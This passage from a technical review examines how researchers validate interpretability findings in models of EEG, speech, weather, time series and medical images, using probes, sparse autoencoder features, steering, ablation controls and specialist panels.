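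Testing on new recordings is not enough if they come from the same people the model was trained on. An earlier study predicted chronic stress from EEG recordings with an accuracy of up to 0.90, using recordings from the same people for training and testing. When Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) put different people in the two groups in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

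The dataset has 70 recordings of 17 people, 14 of whom have the same stress label in every recording. A probe that recognises the person can therefore get the label right without detecting stress. People are easy to recognise from an EEG model's activations. In all three models and on all four datasets that Lin and colleagues examined, the share of variation in activations due to differences between people was 13 to 89 times what it would be in random data.

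Separating people removes this leak, but among 17 people a stable trait such as skull thickness could still correlate with stress by chance, and the probe might use it. Where a property can change, the best remedy is to record the same people in both states. Lin and colleagues used two such datasets, one comparing rest with mental arithmetic and the other comparing normal sleep with sleep deprivation. After they removed the directions that identify the person, probes predicted the state better, by 6 to 12 percentage points.

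Shuffled labels can expose a leak between the training and test sets, provided the researcher shuffles them between people and not between single recordings. All of a person's recordings then share one randomly assigned label. If the probe can still predict these labels better than chance, recordings of the same people are in both sets.

Researchers can also look for features without a probe by removing part of the recording and seeing which features change, though this needs careful controls too. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) removed alpha waves, which repeat 8 to 12 times a second. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 times a second. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha waves changed how often features were active 7.33 times as much as removing the control band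 did.

Most of that difference came from the size of the edit. Alpha waves are much stronger than the faster ones, so removing them alters the recording more. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit until both altered the recording equally, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in eight of the 27 combinations it was no higher than 1. On unaltered recordings, the absolute correlation with alpha strength averaged 0.14 for the features most responsive to alpha removal and 0.10 for comparison features. With the sign included, the average for the responsive features was −0.07, meaning they tended to be slightly less active when alpha waves were stronger, so it would have been premature to label most of them "alpha wave" features.

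### Untrained networks

A feature can pass all these tests and still reflect the input instead of anything the model learned. Heart rate is visible in an ECG, and even a network with random weights preserves some of the information in its input.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this in language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained new SAEs, and had a language model label 100 features from each and test the labels. The scores were often close to those for the trained model, especially in larger models. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. The labels from the random networks therefore described real patterns in the text that survived the random weights.

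Depth made a difference only in the trained models, where features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

Random networks do not always perform this well. The paper cites earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Simon and Zou's scrambled protein model had features for amino acids but none for biological concepts. The control seems most informative for properties that depend on many parts of the input at once.

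For ECGs, a probe may well be able to read the height of one wave from an untrained network, but it is less likely to detect a rhythm disorder. Duan and Qiu's random directions cannot test this, because they come from the activations of trained models. A researcher would have to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and compare its score with the score from the trained model.

### Whether separate runs find the same features

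Many features do not reappear in SAEs trained from other seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations were less consistent across seeds than those that penalise the sum of the activations. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

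In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence. They found that features recurring across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and make predictions. The other features contribute little individually, but groups of them cover the same space in each run.

For example, one SAE might place two features in a plane at 0° and 90°, while another places them at 45° and 135°. No feature in the first SAE has a close match in the second, because the nearest is 45° away, but either pair can describe every point in the plane. A label for the pair might therefore apply to both SAEs, even though a label for a single feature would apply only to the SAE it came from.

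In the ECG models, the directions of matched features from different seeds agreed by at most 0.37 more than random pairs would, averaged over SAE sizes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The spaces covered by the most active features overlapped by up to 0.76.

Some of the disagreement may also come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the language model Gemma 2, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. A medical SAE may therefore reconstruct activations accurately even though its individual features would still change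 with more data, which is a concern when the largest available collection has only thousands of recordings.

Recurrence across seeds supports a feature, but failure to recur is weaker evidence against it, as the discarded zinc features in Boltz-1 showed. If a feature does not recur, a researcher can train a small probe on the group of features around it in each SAE. If every group predicts the measurement about equally well, it is better to label the group than the individual feature.

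### What a probe cannot establish

A probe needs a measurement to predict, so it cannot find a property that nobody recorded. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that their method "verifies rather than discovers". They tested three EEG models on recordings from 3,036 people, but only for abnormality, age, sex and two kinds of medication, because those were the properties in the records.

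A feature that responds to an unrecorded property may also get the wrong label. High potassium in the blood can make one of the waves in an ECG taller. If a feature responded to potassium and the dataset recorded only wave heights, the best match would be the height of that wave. The correlation could be strong and hold up in new patients, but the label would still leave out potassium, which is what matters to a doctor.

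Even recorded properties can be too closely linked to tell apart. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) reports that the directions for slow brain waves and for deep sleep have a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Doctors recognise deep sleep largely by its slow waves, so either label would fit. Choosing between them would require unusual recordings in which one occurs without the other.

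A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues could read abnormality from REVE, one of their EEG models. But when they set the features most closely aligned with abnormality to values typical of normal recordings, the effect was no more specific to abnormality than the effect of changing random features. A property can thus be easy to read even when the model has no features that people can change to affect that property alone.

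Even when changing a feature has the expected effect, the result can be misleading if another probe measures it. In the CADENCE study, reducing one feature lowered the predicted score for a heart condition, while reducing a random feature did not. But the researchers had trained that predictor themselves on CSFM's activations, so the result shows that the predictor relies on the feature but not whether CSFM does.

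A strongly active feature may have little effect on a model's output. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained SAEs on a small model that forecasts quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Multiplying the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by an average of only about 0.03 standard deviations of the data. A probe might well have found information in those features even though the forecasts hardly depended on them.

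## Changing a feature inside the model and measuring the output

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information that a probe can read by changing a feature while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. This test doesn't require anyone to recognise anything in the samples that activate the feature. For example, a person who hears only a click in a 20-millisecond frame can still count the words a speech model gets wrong after the change. Researchers have done this with models of speech, electricity data, weather, fluids, single cells and chess.

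### The arithmetic of an intervention

Ablation, as before, subtracts $z_j\mathbf{d}_j$ from the activations $\mathbf{x}$. Steering either adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction or scales the activation already there:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \gamma z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

In the earlier three-neuron example, a citation of strength 2 produced the activations (2, 2, 2). Scaling the citation feature with $\gamma$ = 0.5 gives (3, 3, 3), and $\gamma$ = −1 gives (0, 0, 0), which is the same result as ablation. If the text contains no citation, $z_j$ is zero and scaling has no effect, but adding $\alpha\mathbf{d}_j$ still inserts a citation signal.

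Many researchers instead run the activations through the SAE, change $\mathbf{z}$, and pass the decoder's output to the next layer. This also throws away whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) avoids this by adding the reconstruction error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ back after the change. Without that step, the fair baseline is the model with the SAE inserted and no feature changed.

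### Steering Whisper away from false speech

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. It also outputs a probability that a recording has no speech in it. Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection whenever this probability was below 0.5 for a clip of noise. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from SAE features and kept the 100 features with the largest weights $\beta_j$, positive or negative. They then moved each feature against its weight:

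$$z_j' = z_j - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)$$

They chose the features using FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds, and tested them on FSD50K and two other collections, MUSAN and WHAM. The rival method, which used no SAE, steered along the difference between the model's average activations on noise clips that caused false detections and on those that did not.

To check for damage, the researchers measured the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

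| Setting | False detections, MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33% | 26% | 51% | 5.2% |
| Rival steering vector | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
| 100 features, $\alpha$ = 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| 100 features, $\alpha$ = 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

At moderate strength, false detections fell by about 70% on average and transcription got only slightly worse. At high strength, false detections almost disappeared, but Whisper could no longer transcribe speech. Someone who tested only noise clips would have missed this failure and preferred the higher strength.

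Inserting the SAE without changing any feature had already cut the WHAM rate from 51% to 36%, so steering accounts for only part of the improvement. Measured from 36%, the average reduction from steering is closer to 63%, which is still large.

The experiment shows that Whisper's speech detection responds to these 100 features together, but it gives little evidence about any one of them. On FSD50K at moderate strength, steering one feature left the rate at 23% and steering ten left it at 21%. Some of the 100 may encode something else, such as hiss or loudness. A good control would change, by the same amount, 100 other features that are equally active on noise. Lowering the 0.5 threshold would also be a useful comparison, because it reduces false detections without changing any feature.

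### A larger test, and damage in another language

Members of the same group ran a larger experiment in June 2026. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used 26,963 test clips without speech and two sizes of Whisper. They counted a hallucination unless both of Whisper's built-in filters rejected the clip, so their starting rates were higher. They also scaled each change by the feature's average activation $\bar z_j$:

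$$z_j' = z_j - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)\,\bar z_j$$

In the small model, steering 25 features in the last layer cut the hallucination rate from 72.6% to 14.1%. In the large model, steering ten features in each of two layers cut it from 86.9% to 27.3%. Steering the last layer along a difference of averages, without an SAE, cut the rate only to 65.6% in the small model and 82.4% in the large one.

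Steering modestly raised the small model's word error rate on clean English recordings, from 3.5% to 4.5%. In Chinese, the character error rate rose from 22% to 79% on one test set and from 27% to 93% on another. Aparin and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the SAE had not been trained on Chinese speech, and inserting the SAE without steering did raise the Chinese error rates. A researcher who tested only English could easily have concluded that the intervention was specific to hallucinations.

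The choice of layer also mattered. With the same settings in the first layer, the small model hallucinated on only 0.9% of clips, but its word error rate on clean English was 124%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. These settings came from the last layer, so a smaller change to the first layer might have caused fewer errors.

Another paper, Calm-Whisper, reduced hallucinations by switching off a few components in the decoder, the part of Whisper that writes the text. On one collection of city sounds, this cut the large model's hallucination rate to 24.1%, compared with 19.9% for SAE steering, with a similar increase in word errors. Interventions in different parts of a model can thus have similar effects, so a successful intervention does not show that the behaviour can be changed only there.

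### Removing features from Chronos

The model Chronos forecasts time series, such as records from electrical equipment. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, March 2026) reports 392 ablations in a version with 710 million weights. Mishra removed one feature at a time, from SAEs with 8,192 features each, in three layers of the encoder, the part that reads the past data. Mishra then measured the change in forecast error using CRPS, which compares a set of sampled forecasts with what happened. A lower CRPS is better.

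All 392 ablations made Chronos's forecasts worse. The largest effect was in the middle layer, where removing one feature raised the error by 38.61, compared with a median increase of 1.26 for the 64 features tested there. Mishra concluded that every tested feature carries information that the model uses.

The results for the final encoder layer suggest a simpler explanation. In the most thorough run on that layer, Mishra tested 200 features on 1,024 stretches of data. The average increase in error was 2.37, the largest was 2.44, and the standard deviation was only 0.03. It is unlikely that 200 different features are almost equally important. When Mishra removed the features cumulatively, the error only went from 3.59 to 3.58 by the time all 200 were gone.

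Most of the increase in that layer therefore probably came from replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Every ablation involved this replacement, and the original score appears to come from Chronos without an SAE. If so, the error would also have risen by about 2.4 with the SAE inserted and no features removed. Running the model this way would test that explanation.

The evidence is stronger in the middle layer, where at least some features seem to matter. Cumulative removal raised the error there from 2.61 to 25.32. Reconstruction damage should be about the same at every step, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. But removing one feature alone did more harm than removing 64 together, so the effects do not add up across features. The estimates may also be unstable, because Mishra drew only four sample forecasts for each stretch of data.

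Mishra also inferred that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes, because the middle layer had the largest effects and 1,024 of its features were labeled "upward level shift". Both findings describe the layer as a whole, so they don't show that the features with this label produced the large effects. Supporting the claim would require showing that removing these features has a larger effect than removing others in the same layer, especially when the data contain a sudden shift.

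### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

With weather models, researchers can also test whether the altered forecast obeys the laws of physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an SAE on GraphCast's eighth layer and found a feature that is active around tropical cyclones. The feature detected cyclones with an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

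They scaled this feature at every step of a ten-day forecast for Hurricane Ida, with $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Strengthening it produced faster winds and lower pressure at the centre, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The storm kept roughly the same path, except at the highest setting, where it grew without limit.

To see whether the altered storms were physically plausible, the researchers used a balance of forces that roughly holds around a real hurricane:

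$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + fv$$

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, calculated from gravity $g$ and the slope of a surface of equal pressure, whose height is $Z$. On the right, $v$ is the wind speed around the eye, $r$ is the distance from the eye and $f$ reflects the Earth's rotation. At intermediate settings, the winds in the forecast closely matched those calculated from the pressure. Random damage would be unlikely to change the winds and the pressure in a way that kept them matched.

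This is good evidence that the feature affects storm strength, but it does not show that "tropical cyclone" is the right label, because a feature for any strong rotation might have the same effect. MacMillan and Ouellette also point out that later layers may have corrected a crude change, in which case the output is physically consistent because of those layers and not the feature.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added controls. They labelled one feature "convection", meaning rising moist air, and another "low-level vorticity", meaning rotation near the surface. In forecasts of seven storms that intensified rapidly, they reduced each feature to its usual level for that place and season on days without a storm. This reduced the storms' deepening, the fall in their central pressure, by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for convection and 3.0 for vorticity.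 Doing the same to control features that were active equally often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because the control features received a much smaller change. Inside the storms, they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was little activity to remove. A control should match the size of the change at the point of intervention. Gu and Last did test random directions of equal size, but only for a group of three convection features, not for the single features behind these figures.

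They also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to underestimate such storms. Strengthening the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51% when they picked the best amount for each storm after seeing the result. When they chose the amount using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4. With the vorticity feature, the median error was 2.5. Adding the average error from the other storms to the forecast, which requires no access to the model's interior, reduced it to 2.3.

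### An effect does not confirm the label

One GraphCast feature clearly matters to the forecast but matches no known property of the atmosphere. It is active at the same points of the model's internal grid whatever the weather, and it stayed there when Gu and Last shifted the weather around the globe. Removing it raised the global error in a standard measure of pressure patterns by 19% two days ahead. Removing another feature with a fixed pattern and similar coverage made almost no difference.

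A label can also describe an effect correctly in one setting but not in another. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a model trained on simulations of many physical systems. They averaged its activations separately for swirling and smooth flows, and used the difference between the two averages as a "vortex" direction. Subtracting this direction removed vortices from a simulated flow.

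That result alone was weak evidence. Walrus predicts how the fluid changes from one step to the next, so an intervention that suppressed all change would also have kept the flow smooth. The researchers therefore added the direction to a smooth flow, and vortices appeared. Creating a phenomenon is usually a harder test than removing one, because damaging the model can easily remove a phenomenon but is less likely to create a specific one.

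The direction also changed the output for other systems. In a simulation of gas with shock waves, adding it produced more rotation and subtracting it produced less, as expected from the label "vortex". In a chemical reaction with no fluid flow, it turned moving spots into spirals, so "rotation" or "spiral pattern" may be a better label.

The first version of the direction also kept a separate value for each location. In a fluid heated from below, adding this direction and subtracting it both increased the circulation. This contradicts a label that means "more of this", because subtracting the direction should then have the opposite effect. The problem went away when the researchers averaged over locations. Testing both signs takes little extra work and can expose a wrong label.

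Steering with the opposite sign can also serve as a negative control. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports steering three video models to make a ball roll right instead of left. Steering rightward reversed many of the balls. Steering leftward, when the balls were already rolling left, reversed none, so the reversals were not just caused by disturbing the model. This control cannot distinguish rightward motion from other properties that occur with it in the training videos.

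To test a label more closely, a researcher should write down what it predicts before intervening, including what should stay the same. Weakening a suspected "ba" feature in Whisper, for example, should cause errors on "ba" but not on "da" or "pa". If errors increase equally on all three, the feature may still matter, but the label is too narrow.

### Pushing activations outside their normal range

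A model may behave strangely when its activations take values that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods produce such values, and notes that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. For example, suppose a feature has an average activation of 2 but is inactive on one clip. With $\alpha$ = 3, steering with the June Whisper formula sets it to 6 or −6, although SAE features are normally never negative.

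Small changes can also push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with noon at (1, 0) and midnight at (−1, 0). Steering halfway from noon to midnight in a straight line gives (0, 0), which doesn't represent any time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curve instead, so the halfway point would be 6 p.m. or 6 a.m.

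The simplest safeguard is to try several strengths and look for an effect that grows steadily from small changes. An effect that appears only at the highest strength is more likely to result from damage. Researchers can also replace a feature's activation with its value on another real input instead of setting it to zero, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists among the ways to keep such tests closer to normal activations. However, a combination of two normal values may still be abnormal.

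A control can help even when an intervention unavoidably pushes activations somewhat away from normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared interventions at two neighbouring positions in a text. The interventions moved the activations about equally far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, which general disruption would not explain.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

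Removing a feature can also have little effect on the output even when the feature's label is correct, because the model may hold the same information in many places. Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 of 6,144 features before a classifier could no longer identify a speaker's accent. Removing any one of them would probably have changed very little.

Steering can run into the same difficulty. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports an attempt to change the direction of motion that a video model represents. Before steering, the direction read by a separate probe was off target by an average of 83 degrees. Steering along one to five directions in activation space left the error above 50 degrees, and it took about 20 to reduce it to 12 degrees. This shows that the information is spread across many directions, although the researchers measured the effect on the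 probe's reading, not on a video the model produced.

Ablating a feature can also have no visible effect even though the model normally uses it, because other parts of the model can compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which researchers removed one part of a language model and later parts, normally inactive on the task, took over.

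If ablating a feature doesn't change the output, a researcher can ablate it with increasingly large groups of related features and compare the results with ablating random groups of equally active features. The researcher can also strengthen the feature, since other components may compensate when it is missing but not when it is too strong. To test for compensation, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding later components at the values they had before it. If the output then changes, those components had been compensating for the missing feature.

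### The interpretability illusion and the reply to it

Some researchers find directions by training them to change the output instead of taking them from an SAE. They usually test a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one by patching, which means running the model on input B but giving it the value along $\mathbf{v}$ from input A:

$$\mathbf{x}_B' = \mathbf{x}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

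Makelov and colleagues showed that this can succeed with a direction that the model does not normally use. In their smallest example, a network turns an input $x$ into three numbers, ($x$, 0, $x$). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always equals $x$. Only the third number carries the input to the output, because the network ignores the first when computing the output and the second, which could change the output, is always zero.

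We can also patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network would give the same output for an actual input of 5, but the patch didn't change the third number, which normally determines the output. Instead, the first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second number, which changes the output.

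The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Patching one whole component strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching only a trained direction inside that component weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the preference weakened by only 13.5%. A direction trained elsewhere in the model passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

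Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The small network gives the objection some support, because describing its three numbers in rotated coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that in real models such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

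Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a test that does not depend on who is right about the definition. They compare the effect of a trained direction with the effect of patching all the activations at the same place. They prove that if a researcher splits the activations into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

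In the three-number network, the contributions add up exactly to the total effect. Patching everything from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. The combined direction contributes 4, the third number 4, and the remaining direction −4. A direction chosen purely for the largest effect would raise the output by about 8.3, more than twice as much as patching everything.

The same thing happens in language models. On a film-review task with the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess across the models they tested by training directions to match the effect of a real change of input instead of maximizing the effect. A larger effect is therefore not by itself better evidence that a direction carries the concept. Patching the whole state provides a reference that involves no training.

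SAE features are less prone to this problem because SAE training does not reward effects on the output. But the problem returns if a researcher tries thousands of features at several strengths and reports the largest effect. As with probes, the remedy is to choose the feature and strength before measuring the effect on new inputs.

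## Putting altered examples before a panel of specialists

Interventions can show that a feature affects a model's output, but people still have to work out what the feature represents. With medical images, researchers can alter the image instead of the activations and ask specialists what differs between two versions of the same scan. A doctor who sees nothing unusual in a set of photographs may notice at once that a blood vessel widens between two versions of one. Researchers had good reason to try this because networks had begun to detect things in medical images that doctors could not see.

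### Sex in the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on 284,335 patients' photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The networks estimated a patient's age to within 3.3 years on average. They also predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97, although eye doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs.

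To find out where the information was, the researchers made heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. Three ophthalmologists (eye doctors) looked at 100 heatmaps for each risk factor, in shuffled order and without knowing which risk factor each one was for. For sex, they agreed that the heatmap highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. They marked vessels on 98% of the heatmaps for blood pressure but only 1% of those for body mass index, so they were not simply seeing vessels everywhere.

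The heatmaps show where a network finds information, but not whether it depends on the width, colour or shape of what is there. They also came from smaller networks than the ones that made the best predictions, and the two kinds may rely on different cues. The published categories were vessels, optic disc and "nonspecific", so they could not single out the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) suggests that the fovea matters too, because its model predicted sex correctly for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with a diseased fovea.

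### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category and not a biological one. The AUROC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays and stayed high on chest X-rays from other hospitals. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

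The obvious explanations did not account for how well the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a predictor that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. The researchers also tested bone density by capping the brightness of the images to hide differences between bones. New networks trained on these images still reached about 0.95 for Black patients.

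Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images. Networks trained on images of 160 by 160 pixels scored above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance. Other networks did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, adds that the radiologists on the team could not tell that some of these images were X-rays. Performance fell more when the researchers added noise (0.74–0.80) or blur (0.64–0.72). According to the preprint, they altered only the test images in those two cases, so part of the drop may have come from the networks' lack of training on such images.

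No single part of the image was essential either. The preprint reports an AUROC of 0.90–0.91 for White patients no matter which ninth of the image the researchers blanked out, and 0.87–0.88 when they kept only one of the three squares along the top. Five radiologists examined heatmaps and found no region that consistently mattered. The information seems to be redundant, much as HuBERT's information about a vowel was.

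### What later work has explained

Brightness is probably part of the answer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues in which a histogram was enough to identify race. A histogram counts how many pixels have each shade of grey but does not record where they are. This fits the result for 4 by 4 images, which are too coarse to show much anatomy but preserve overall brightness. Brightness cannot be the whole answer, because the filter that left only fine texture also removed overall brightness.

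Some of these cues may come from how hospitals take images. *RadDiff* (2026) used a program that describes in words how two sets of images differ to compare chest X-rays of White and Asian patients. It concludes that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors, although a comparison of two groups is a narrow basis for such a general claim. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* similarly reports that classifiers of heart MRI scans depended mainly on regions outside the heart, and that cropping tightly around the heart reduced their accuracy almost to chance. With heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that race prediction was less accurate, carried over poorly to other hospitals and seemed to work through known confounders, which are factors linked to both the image and the property being predicted, such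 as the type of machine. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) warns that staining and scanning can create similar links in tissue slides.

However, a cue that is easy to destroy is not necessarily artificial. In *Drop the shortcuts*, distorting chest X-rays lowered the AUROC for age by 16.4%, even though ageing certainly changes the body. The AUROC fell by 17% for race and only 0.6% for sex, but this difference doesn't show that only the sex cues are anatomical.

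Retinal sex prediction is less well explained, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind it as still elusive. One candidate is central retinal thickness, which *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found to be lower in women even after adjusting for eye length. It is unclear how much of that difference a flat photograph would capture.

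Most of these studies test what information a network can extract, not whether it uses that information to diagnose disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tries to separate the two by erasing demographic information from a model's activations and measuring how much disease prediction worsens. A drop alone would be ambiguous, since age can be a misleading shortcut but also has real biological links to disease. The researchers therefore also compare patients matched for age.

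### Making altered images with StylEx

Doctors looking at a heatmap had to guess what had changed inside the highlighted region. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) developed a way to show them the change. Their paper appeared in eBioMedicine in 2024.

They first trained a classifier $C$ to predict a property, such as whether a patient smokes. If $C$ does well on new images, the images must contain information related to that property.

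They then trained an image generator called StylEx. An encoder $E$ turns a real image $X$ into a list of numbers, and a generator $G$ turns the numbers back into an image. A third network, $D$, learns to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. Training balances three goals:

$$\min_{E,G}\,\max_{D}\;\left(L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{cls}}\right)$$

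The first term measures realism, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises visible differences between the copy and the original. The last term ties the generator to the classifier:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(C(X),\,C(G(E(X)))\big)$$

This penalty is zero if the classifier gives the copy the same probabilities as the original. If the classifier gives the original a 90% chance of showing a smoker's eye and the copy only 50%, the penalty is about 0.37. Without this term, the generator could leave out a faint cue and still produce a convincing copy.

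The researchers then looked for which of the generator's internal numbers affect the classifier. StylEx has 5,952 of them, and the researchers dropped 2,048 that tended to cause coarse, unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining number by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each class, and counted how often the classifier's probability moved by more than 0.15. A number passed if this happened in roughly 10% of the images from both classes or 20% from one. The researchers adjusted these percentages by hand to leave about ten numbers per classifier, and called the resulting visible changes attributes. An attribute can therefore pass even if it hardly changes the classifier's probability for most images.

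Finally, the researchers showed the attributes to a panel of machine learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists. For each attribute, the panel watched five animated images in which only that attribute changed, and saw how the classifier's predictions changed. The specialists described what they saw, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

One expert in each field chose a subset of the attributes for the panel to discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This saves time, but it may remove the very cues that no specialist would recognise.

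Researchers could in principle use the method to label an SAE feature by replacing the classifier's prediction with the feature's activation. The panel would then see what makes the feature stronger or weaker in an otherwise similar image.

### What the panel concluded

Lang and colleagues tried eight tasks using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. The table lists 15 of the attributes they found.

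| Task (AUROC) | Change that raises the prediction | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract (0.87) | Spokes in the lens | Known |
| | Dimmer red reflection from the eye | Known |
| Low haemoglobin (0.79) | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known |
| | Thicker eyeliner | Confounded |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar (0.70) | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new |
| | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Confounded |
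| Smoking (0.71) | Wider retinal veins | Known |
| High blood pressure (0.78) | Narrower retinal arteries | Known |
| Male sex, from the retina (0.94) | More visible vessels behind the retina | Unresolved |
| Abnormal chest X-ray (0.97) | Larger left side of the heart | Known |
| | Wider central chest or more prominent aorta | Known |
| | Change in exposure | Confounded |
| Black race, from chest X-rays (0.96) | More conspicuous bones | Unresolved |
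| | Smaller upper lungs | Probably confounded |
| | Lower collarbones | Probably confounded |

The known attributes act as positive controls. Several of the other attributes came from classifiers that were not very accurate. Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUROC of about 0.8, but the blood sugar classifier reached only 0.70, so the paler eyelid margin may be at best a weak sign of diabetes. The panel suggested that the paler margin reflects disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes.

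The eyeliner attribute shows why a mixed panel is useful. The engineers described it as eye makeup. The medical specialist pointed out that women wear more makeup and also have lower haemoglobin on average, so the classifier could be using makeup as a clue to sex. The researchers had trained the classifier to predict sex as well, and thicker eyeliner raised its prediction that the patient was female.

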